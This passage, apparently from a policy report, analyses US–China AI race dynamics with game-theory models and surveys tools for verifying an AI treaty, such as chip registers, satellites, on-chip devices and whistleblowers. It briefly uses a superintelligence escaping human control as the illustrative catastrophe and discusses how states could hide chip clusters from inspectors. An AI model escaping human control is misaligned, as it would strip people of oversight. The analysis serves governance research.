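Russia voted for the UN panel and helped found WAICO, which fits its preference for bodies the West does not control. It has far less computing power than the United States or China, so it matters mainly for its Security Council veto and as a country where a developer might evade a treaty. In 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that let Americans inspect its nuclear forces. It would probably resist foreign inspectors in its data centres too.

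### Seats, access and sovereignty

Guterres said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would include only the United States and China, at least at first. Two governments can decide faster than 193, and decisions about dangerous training runs may be urgent. But other countries' parliaments would have to accept limits on their own chip factories and data centres from a council in which their countries have no vote. China would also be in an odd position, because it has campaigned for years against a handful of countries governing AI.

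Access to the technology may matter even more. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (August 2026) described advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities as concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Countries without them can easily see limits on AI as a way to preserve that concentration. Xi addresses this fear when he warns of a "new historical injustice".

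Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department set up in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, has 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues' participants said that many of these American partners also want reassurance about access to American models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, which suggests that some governments would rather have two suppliers than choose a side.

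If a treaty guaranteed chips to countries that accept inspections, as Scher and colleagues' draft partly does, this fear could become a reason to join. Such a treaty would be harder to reconcile with China's support for open source, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. That support may be weakening. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to some Chinese open-source models, though it is unclear whether the motive is safety or protecting Chinese know-how.

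Governments also want national control over their data centres, which hospitals, banks and armed forces increasingly depend on. A register of large sites would reduce that control only a little. Governments would find it much harder to accept foreign inspectors who could see what the chips were doing, or a foreign power that could switch them off. Both measures would conflict with China's appeals to sovereignty and Europe's plans for sovereign AI.

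These problems are smaller in a deal between two powers. If the panel's figures are right, the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between just the two would cover most frontier training. But developers could still move to a third country, and as algorithms improve, they could do more with the remaining 10%. A universal treaty would close those gaps, but negotiators would have to satisfy governments that mainly want help building AI.

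Participants in research by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. If they are right, the two countries would settle the difficult terms first and the UN would then help to bring in other states, which is the reverse of the order China officially favours.

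### Whether middle powers could start alone

Middle powers could begin some of this work without the United States or China. They could agree on common tests, report serious incidents to one another and recognise each other's assessments. They could also ban superintelligence at home, as ControlAI hopes, but such a ban would cover at most about a tenth of the computing power in the panel's figures. To affect the rest, they would need leverage over American and Chinese developers.

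The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea have leverage through the supply chain for chips. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors for the most advanced of them. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers need. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, along with America's Micron, make the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. If the four countries withheld these goods together, companies could build few new frontier data centres.

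This leverage would be hard to use. Existing chips would keep working, so a boycott would slow the growth of computing power but not stop training. The Netherlands already blocks sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China, so a boycott would first hurt Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. American companies also supply essential parts for ASML's machines, and American forces help to defend all four countries. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, which suggests closer cooperation with Washington on chips rather than confrontation.

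A milder form of pressure is to make access to customers conditional on following rules. The EU already does this, because the AI Act's duties also apply to American and Chinese companies that sell powerful models in Europe. If Britain, Canada, Japan and India imposed the same duties, few companies would want to lose all those markets. But a developer could comply for the models it sells and still use a more capable one internally to speed up its own research, which rules about sales would not cover.

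## Whether restraint serves American and Chinese interests

Other governments have little influence over what American and Chinese developers do inside their data centres, so a treaty depends mainly on whether the United States and China would be better off with one. Opponents usually argue that either country would lose too much by stopping while the other continued. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that argument holds.

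### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Winning the race is worth +10 to a country and losing it −10. If both pause, each gets 0. If there is a disaster, such as a superintelligence escaping human control, each gets −100. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the best choice changes as the danger grows.

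Let r be the chance of disaster if only one country races, and q the chance if both do. A country that races alone can expect 10(1 − r) − 100r, or 10 − 110r. The country that pauses loses the race and still suffers any disaster, so it can expect −10(1 − r) − 100r, or −10 − 90r. If both race, each wins half the time when they avoid disaster, so the gains and losses cancel out and each can expect −100q.

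| Chance of disaster | Racing alone | Pausing while the rival races | Both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5%, q = 10% | +4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | 0 |
| r = 10%, q = 15% | −1 | −19 | −15 | 0 |
| r = 30%, q = 40% | −23 | −37 | −40 | 0 |

When r is 5% and q is 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 4.5 instead of 0 if the rival pauses, and −10 instead of −14.5 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and end up at −10, although both would prefer a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to pause is worth little unless someone can catch and punish cheating.

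At 10% and 15%, a country that races against a pausing rival can expect to lose 1 point, so it does better to pause as well. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because it would lose 15 points by racing and 19 by pausing. Because each country does better by matching the other, this is an assurance game, or stag hunt. A treaty could work here mainly by giving each side confidence that the other will pause.

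At 30% and 40%, each country does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. So neither would need a treaty in order to pause, though both might want one to restrain everyone else.

With these payoffs, pausing is the best response to a pause once r exceeds about 9%. Pausing is much harder to justify against a rival that races, because q must exceed 10% plus nine-tenths of r, which means the second racer must add a lot of danger. If one racer is as dangerous as two, a country that pauses faces the same risk and also loses the race, so it should race against a racing rival however terrible the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race whose winner gains a large advantage, and similarly finds that the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. To have reason to pause, a government must therefore not only fear a disaster but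 also believe that its own restraint would make one less likely.

### The original race model

Models of this kind go back to "Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each competitor in the 2016 model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which reflects its chance of avoiding disaster. Because precautions take time, a competitor's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

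Suppose one developer has a capability of 0.7 and another 0.6. If both choose full safety, the stronger one wins. The weaker one can overtake it by cutting its safety to 0.8, and the stronger one can regain first place by cutting its own to just below 0.9. If neither is willing to lose, this continues until the weaker developer's safety reaches zero. By then the stronger one's safety has fallen to 0.1, equal to its original lead in capability.

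In this model, everyone gets zero in a disaster, and a developer that loses to a bitter enemy also gets zero. A disaster is therefore never worse for a developer than the worst defeat, which helps to explain why competitors take such risks.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) drops that assumption and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interests. In its model, one country leads and the other lags. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms each country by C. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if it wins, it runs a 15% risk of catastrophe that it would not take by pausing.

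Each country has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one it will pause if its rival does, and above the higher one it will pause even if its rival races:

- Lower threshold: W(1 − e^(−B))L / (1 − s) − 1
- Higher threshold: sW(e^B − 1)L / (1 − s) − 1

Here L is the country's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and s = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. The boost from racing, B, equals (1 − s)/σ, where a small σ means a slight advantage in capability usually decides the race.

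For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1, σ = 0.1), a mutual pause can hold if a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing alone makes sense only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds the countries are in an assurance game, in which it makes sense for each to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Both thresholds fall if the winner's advantage is smaller or the race is less predictable.

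Anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction would put C far above nine, so according to this model both countries should already be pausing. One reason they aren't may be that their leaders don't believe the risk is as high as 15%. Roussel and colleagues take that figure from surveys of AI researchers, and acknowledge that median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5%.

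The model also understates how much a country gives up by pausing. If both countries pause, one of them still eventually wins, and does so safely. If one pauses while an equal rival races, the one that pauses keeps an 18% chance of winning, whereas a country that really stopped training would have almost none. The "moratorium" in the formulas is therefore closer to pacing than to the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, although the paper presents it as support for the latter. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement, and the paper has not yet undergone peer review.

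Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders increasingly see the loss of control as harmful. They cite American opinion polls, the 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, the Bletchley summit, and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and little of this evidence concerns leaders in Beijing. The evidence shows that many people became more worried, but not that either government has crossed a threshold.

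### What would make restraint hold

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a less mathematical argument to arrive at an assurance game. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Because a race would increase several kinds of catastrophic risk, they lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, but with that change alone the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

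They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country that builds AGI first may not dominate its rivals. Its lead might be too small, or spies could steal the model. They rate current security at AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would keep out the most capable states. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since cooperation could also produce shared safety research and lower the risk of war.

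Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of these numbers matters. The outcome depends on whether a government would rather share a safe world or win alone, and one that strongly prefers to win faces the prisoner's dilemma again. Even with their final numbers, a country does better to race if its rival races. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race, but they doubt that anyone could be certain, because each country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

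Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from an agreement that two powers have already signed. Special processors attached to AI chips would let each side check how the other uses them. If both comply, each gets 1. Let V be the value of winning a race, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first country to cheat goes on to win. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

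V × (1 − d) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that V might be 1.5 and d 10%. At those values, the agreement is stable if a cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning, which depends largely on how quickly the other side would notice. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%. The result depends heavily on how much each leader values dominance, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie also count losing as no better than catastrophe, but they admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that this could make cheating more tempting when the danger is low.

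The catastrophe in Aarne and Petrie's model could also be a war between the racing powers. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, both countries might lose control of superintelligence, or the two might go to war. They think war is possible because AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they would win. One might also attack if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. But leaders who consider superintelligence science fiction have little reason to start a war over it, though their disbelief also makes a treaty harder to reach.

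### China's lag and what it does to a deal

China is clearly behind the United States in AI, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures. The gap between their models looks smaller, at about six months by Scher and colleagues' mid-2025 estimate.

According to the panel, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If China is still six months behind, that rate implies that the best Chinese agents can complete tasks between a third and a little over half as long as those the best American agents can. The real gap may be larger than released models suggest, because the US government has held up some American releases.

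A gap between the two countries changes their incentives. Suppose the United States would win 80% of the time if both made the same choice. With the other values unchanged, Roussel and colleagues' formulas put the American threshold for joining a mutual pause near zero, while China's roughly doubles to 3.1. If America's chance were 90%, it would pause even if China raced once C exceeded about 1, but China would join the pause only if C exceeded about 3.7. Between those two values, America would pause and China would race to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

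In Aarne and Petrie's model, the country leading the AI race is more reluctant to join a treaty than the laggard. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as joining, and racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, then the expected value of racing is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 times the value of joining, so the leader would refuse. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were 17%, or if the laggard offered concessions.

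These results differ because they are based on different kinds of agreement. Roussel and colleagues assume that the leader keeps its lead during a pause, whereas Aarne and Petrie assume a fairly equal agreement in which the leader gives up its advantage. An agreement that preserves America's lead would suit Washington, but Beijing would be hard to persuade. The reverse is true of an agreement that lets China catch up.

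The two countries' public arguments fit this pattern. In Dario Amodei's view, a large lead over autocracies would give democracies the "breathing room" to slow down (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). Xin Qiang of Fudan University objected that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages (Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

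Amodei's argument has some support in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a larger lead lets the leader keep more safety precautions. But a lead only improves safety if the leader uses it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues make this point in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should get far ahead and then use part of its lead to solve alignment. They note that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so, and that China might act in the meantime.

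Washington could instead offer China better access to chips in return for limits on training. That would give Beijing something it wants but shrink the American lead, so the limits would have to be very reliable. Inspections could also increase the temptation to cheat if they revealed that the countries were nearly level. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that competitors who know too much about one another's progress take more risks.

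### Whether China is racing

If China would race towards superintelligence whatever America did, American restraint would achieve much less. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, seems to assume something like this. He warned that rushed regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China", CBS News reports. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said China had "already rejected" slowing down, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

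Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This announcement by a company is the clearest Chinese sign of such an ambition. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, the Associated Press reported.

Other evidence suggests that governments are not leading a sprint. The Associated Press describes American companies as pursuing the most advanced models, while China tries to get people everywhere to adopt its cheaper, open-source ones. A government that expected its next model to give it control of the world would probably not let anyone download the current one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in 2025 governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and that researchers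 still moved between the two countries.

Rendall and colleagues likewise see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that American-linked actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if officials fear China more than they fear AI. The US government has also been inconsistent, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

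Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as "Against racing to AGI" and the moratorium paper, so their shared conclusions are not independent. A secret programme would also leave few public traces. Above all, China's restraint may not be voluntary, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a country that doesn't want to race from one that can't yet. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan explains in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* that Chinese companies have limited computing power and therefore see AI that improves itself beyond human control as a long way off.

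Public evidence suggests that China is trying hard to catch up and to spread its models, and that it has not yet made superintelligence a national goal. Its refusal to slow down is consistent with this, because a country that is behind can reject a slowdown just to catch up. But China could start racing toward superintelligence if it got more chips, or if its leaders decided that America was already racing and would not stop.

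### What leaders believe and whom they answer to

The models' recommendations apply only to a government that accepts their probabilities. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News, and Chan says that China's leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. For a leader who puts both r and q at zero, the illustrative game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a mutual race is no worse than a mutual pause, and racing alone brings 10 points.

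For restraint to work, each government has to take the danger seriously and know that the other does too. Suppose American leaders came to believe the risks were 10% and 15%, while Chinese leaders still put them at 5% and 10%. China would race whatever America did, and the Americans, if they knew this, would race too.

Leaders may also picture a different disaster from the one in the models. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. That preference makes sense only if their owners can control them. Chan says Beijing worries more that AI could help create a mass movement strong enough to topple the Communist Party. This gives it a reason to control what chatbots tell Chinese citizens, but not necessarily to limit how capable the underlying AI models are.

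Neither country decides as a single person would. A company may want to race when its country should not, because it would keep much of the profit from winning while the rest of the world would share the harm from a disaster. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years, which can make a short-term lead more attractive than long-term safety. In China, the internet regulator writes rules for AI while the industry ministry promotes the industry, and the two may disagree about the value of a pause.

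Some measures would make sense without any agreement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which both countries keep developing AI and each reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Rendall and colleagues propose that the two countries share what they learn, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This approach suits better testing and security but not a slowdown, because how much a country loses by slowing down depends on whether its rival slows down too.

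## Whether cheating could be detected in time

A government that agrees to slow AI down will want evidence that its rival is doing the same, and will need it early enough to respond. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, warns that states may refuse limits without such evidence.

Good inspection methods would not guarantee that cheating is detected in time, because the most reliable ones let foreigners into data centres that may hold military secrets or a company's most valuable code. A government may want to inspect its rival but refuse to admit the rival's inspectors.

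### The tools

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs. (A GPU is the type of chip that most developers use to train AI.) Inspectors must ensure that chips in declared data centres are not used for anything forbidden, that new chips go only to declared data centres, and that nobody has hidden a large number of existing chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the tools for these jobs. Most times in the table are its estimates, which assume strong political support. The entries for people and intelligence services follow Baker and colleagues.

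| Tool | What it could detect | Time until ready | Access a state must grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Missing chips | Under a year | Sales records and checks at factories |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that leave a declared site | 2–4 years | Each chip's rough location |
| Satellites | Large undeclared data centres | Under a year | None |
| Inspections and cameras | Missing or altered chips | Under 2 years | Entry to data centres |
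| Devices beside chips | Forbidden training | 2–3 years | Physical access to fit them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Ready | Private contact with staff |
| Intelligence services | Secret projects and false declarations | Ready | None |

### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could record each chip there and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work even with a very low compute threshold, because inspectors would track every chip. But China would have to let inspectors into its own chip factories, which it is building partly to escape foreign control.

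Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies. Of the rest, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further research could probably trace many of these, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. If those million chips were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could perform about 10^27 operations in a month. That is an upper limit on what someone could be hiding, and nobody has shown that such a cluster exists.

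Governments may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A chip could show its rough location by answering signals from several servers, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. The chip would need a secret digital key that its owner could not extract, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a state. This method is less intrusive for governments than an inspection because it reveals little about the chip besides its location.

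### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission. They work well for data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment they need looks out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. This is one study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

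The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a building with 100 chips looks ordinary from outside. Electricity records are also ambiguous, and inspectors can see them only if utilities cooperate. A steady load of 10 megawatts might come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips.

These limits matter because a site with a thousand H100s could reach the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in about a month, and satellites would probably miss it. A government that tried to conceal a site might hide a much bigger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other two jobs do. However, if inspectors controlled all new chips, a cheat could use only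 the chips it had hidden before the treaty began.

### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, check their serial numbers and install cameras to verify that nobody removes or alters them, but it is harder to verify what the chips are doing.

One of the simpler methods restricts the connections between chips. Operators would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Training a large model requires the groups to exchange a lot of data, whereas answering users' questions in text does not. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. But slow links would hamper some legal uses, such as generating video, and new training methods might need less communication between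 groups.

Inspectors could be more certain if they had access to code. An operator would keep a record of its chips' work, and inspectors would rerun part of that work in a data centre that both governments trusted. If the results matched and the record accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little time would be left for a forbidden training run. But a model's code and weights might by then be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and each side would have to believe that the data centre could not leak them.

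Scher and Thiergart emphasise that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. In the extreme case, inspectors would check that chips stayed switched off, which they could do today.

### Devices attached to chips

Monitoring devices could give inspectors similar evidence with less access. Baker and colleagues consider security features inside the chips, taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Security features would give the clearest view, but owners might have to replace older chips that lack them. Engineers could add taps or sensors to existing chips. A secure computer would compare the readings with the operator's declaration and report only whether they matched.

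Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but many of the devices involved do not exist yet. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make much more progress.

Each government would also worry that the other had built a hidden weakness into the devices. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from rival countries should design the devices together and justify every choice to each other. If the countries couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results.

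Inspectors would still need to check what the factory produced. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of selecting at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. Testing more devices would raise that chance, but detailed tests are expensive.

### People and intelligence services

Someone inside a secret project could reveal what satellites and sensors miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards. The rewards are modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the penalties the agency collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing is least reliable when a government runs the secret project, because it can choose loyal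 staff and threaten anyone who talks.

Governments already have intelligence services, which can investigate without the other side's consent. But other countries may be unable to check the services' evidence, so a government that found a violation might struggle to persuade its allies to respond.

People matter most for enforcing limits on research because research leaves few physical traces. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half the algorithmic advances used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

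Even so, researchers could not easily do everything in secret. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and most would probably obey a law against doing so. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

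### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold prevents less each year as algorithms improve, even if inspectors enforce it perfectly. Suppose developers need 10^25 operations to train a model with a certain capability today, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, developers would need 10^25 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24 operations.

The required cluster also shrinks. Today's training run would occupy 10,000 H100s for about a month, at a site that satellites could probably find. Two years later, about 1,100 H100s could complete the same run in the same time, and satellites would probably miss the site. After four years, about 120 would be enough.

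The factor of three is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, so the example uses the slowest rate. At 60 times a year, the requirement would fall in two years to about 2.8 × 10^21 operations, which three H100s could perform in a month.

A single factor for algorithmic progress also hides differences between algorithms. Some help large training runs more than small ones, so a small secret cluster might not get the full benefit. An effective ban on research would also slow progress. Because negotiators cannot know the rate of progress in advance, an adjustable threshold, like the one in the draft treaty, would work better than a fixed schedule.

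The treaty's parties would also have to agree on an initial ceiling for training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take only 10^24 a little over six years from now.

### The argument that time is running out

Outdated thresholds are one of fifteen developments that Barnett, who works with Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Several concern hardware. Smugglers or legal buyers could scatter chips too widely for inspectors to find, and states that expect a treaty might stockpile them. Other developments would make thresholds less useful, such as better ways of training one model across many small sites. Somebody could also train a catastrophically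 dangerous model before governments act. Restraint could become politically impossible if economies came to depend on ever better AI, or if the United States and China went to war.

Barnett also judges how easily governments could reverse each development. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind. Gathering up scattered chips would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method.

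A dangerous model would be nearly as permanent. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it, but anyone with a copy could run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare before anyone trains such a model, and warns that they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it.

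This warning is hard to test because it would justify acting early at any date. Barnett supports it with current trends, such as chip smuggling and the automation of AI research, but these don't show how much time is left. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings suggest that governments would not lose every tool at once. They expect chip production to remain concentrated for years and think falling thresholds would make known chips more expensive, but not impossible, to monitor. The ability to find hidden chips is the most urgent concern.

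Barnett also sets a demanding standard, asking whether governments could still enforce a treaty as strict as his institute's draft. A government that wanted to slow AI by a year or two could tolerate more undetected training, although it would need many of the same tools.

Barnett's precautions also have drawbacks. He wants governments to restrict exports of chipmaking machines and to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. These steps would help inspectors but would also give a few large companies more control over computing power and reinforce China's suspicion that safety is an excuse to hold it back. Barnett considers the drawbacks of his recommendations relatively small, but smaller companies and Chinese officials may disagree.

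### How long inspectors would have

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan examines how long a pause could last before inspectors would find cheating too late. Gan imagines two countries that agree to stop making AI more capable when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must notice and restart before the follower overtakes it.

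If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its progress initially comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this help shrinks as the gap closes. But both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader would then have less than half as much time to respond as at the beginning of the pause, even though the capability gap between the countries' permitted models had not changed.

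Gan then works out how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. If the rival catches a cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Let p be the chance of this. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

The probability p of detecting a violation in time must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. If monitoring would uncover a violation at a monthly rate m, and the discovery would be useful for w months, then p = 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w.

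Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and monitoring costs it 27 × m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to detect cheating. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to prevent cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
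|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has equal computing power and relies on its own research | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive success. In the simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first once it restarts, so a government that cared only about reaching that stage first would have less to fear from temporarily losing its lead.

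When Gan uses much higher catastrophe risks, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, cooperation works only from about month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so the follower could cheat without fear of retaliation.

The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates, because a country with more chips can break out of a pause faster. Gan assumes that computing power grows whatever the countries agree, but a treaty that limited chip production would slow that growth and so delay the dates. This could matter for the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, and for Finke's proposed five-year cap.

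Politicians may also want more certainty than Gan's example provides. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating no better than complying, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If the leader insisted on a 90% chance of catching the follower in time, even at the start of the pause, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either would pay for, by Gan's formula.

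### Intrusiveness, assurance and what to build first

More intrusive monitoring would usually find violations sooner, but it costs governments money and requires them to give up some secrecy. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model leaves out this security risk, so it may overstate how much monitoring governments would accept.

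Baker and colleagues propose to protect secrets by having devices report as little as possible and by monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months. But governments could not keep exempting smaller projects as algorithms improved and needed fewer chips. Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action, since a device that can switch off a rival's chips could be abused.

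Governments could build much of the system before they agree on any limits. They could register the chips within their borders, protect whistleblowers and require new chips to report their location. Even an American administration that opposes a treaty has a reason to do some of this, because better tracking would help it enforce its export controls. Baker and colleagues add that if officials could check how buyers abroad use American chips, they might replace some bans on sales to whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

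Monitoring devices and a shared data centre would take longer, so Scher and Thiergart want work on them to begin early. In 2026, Barnett still saw a need to progress from prototypes and demonstrations to devices that can withstand attacks by states. He also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are. Their engineers could begin by trying to defeat each other's devices at a small test site whose chips held no secret models. Neither government would have to promise to limit AI, and both would learn which kinds of access the other was willing to grant.

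## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not agreed to limit AI or to let each other's inspectors into data centres. They reached most of these agreements in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments usually publish separate summaries of their meetings, and some of the reported agreements appear only in interviews.

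### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

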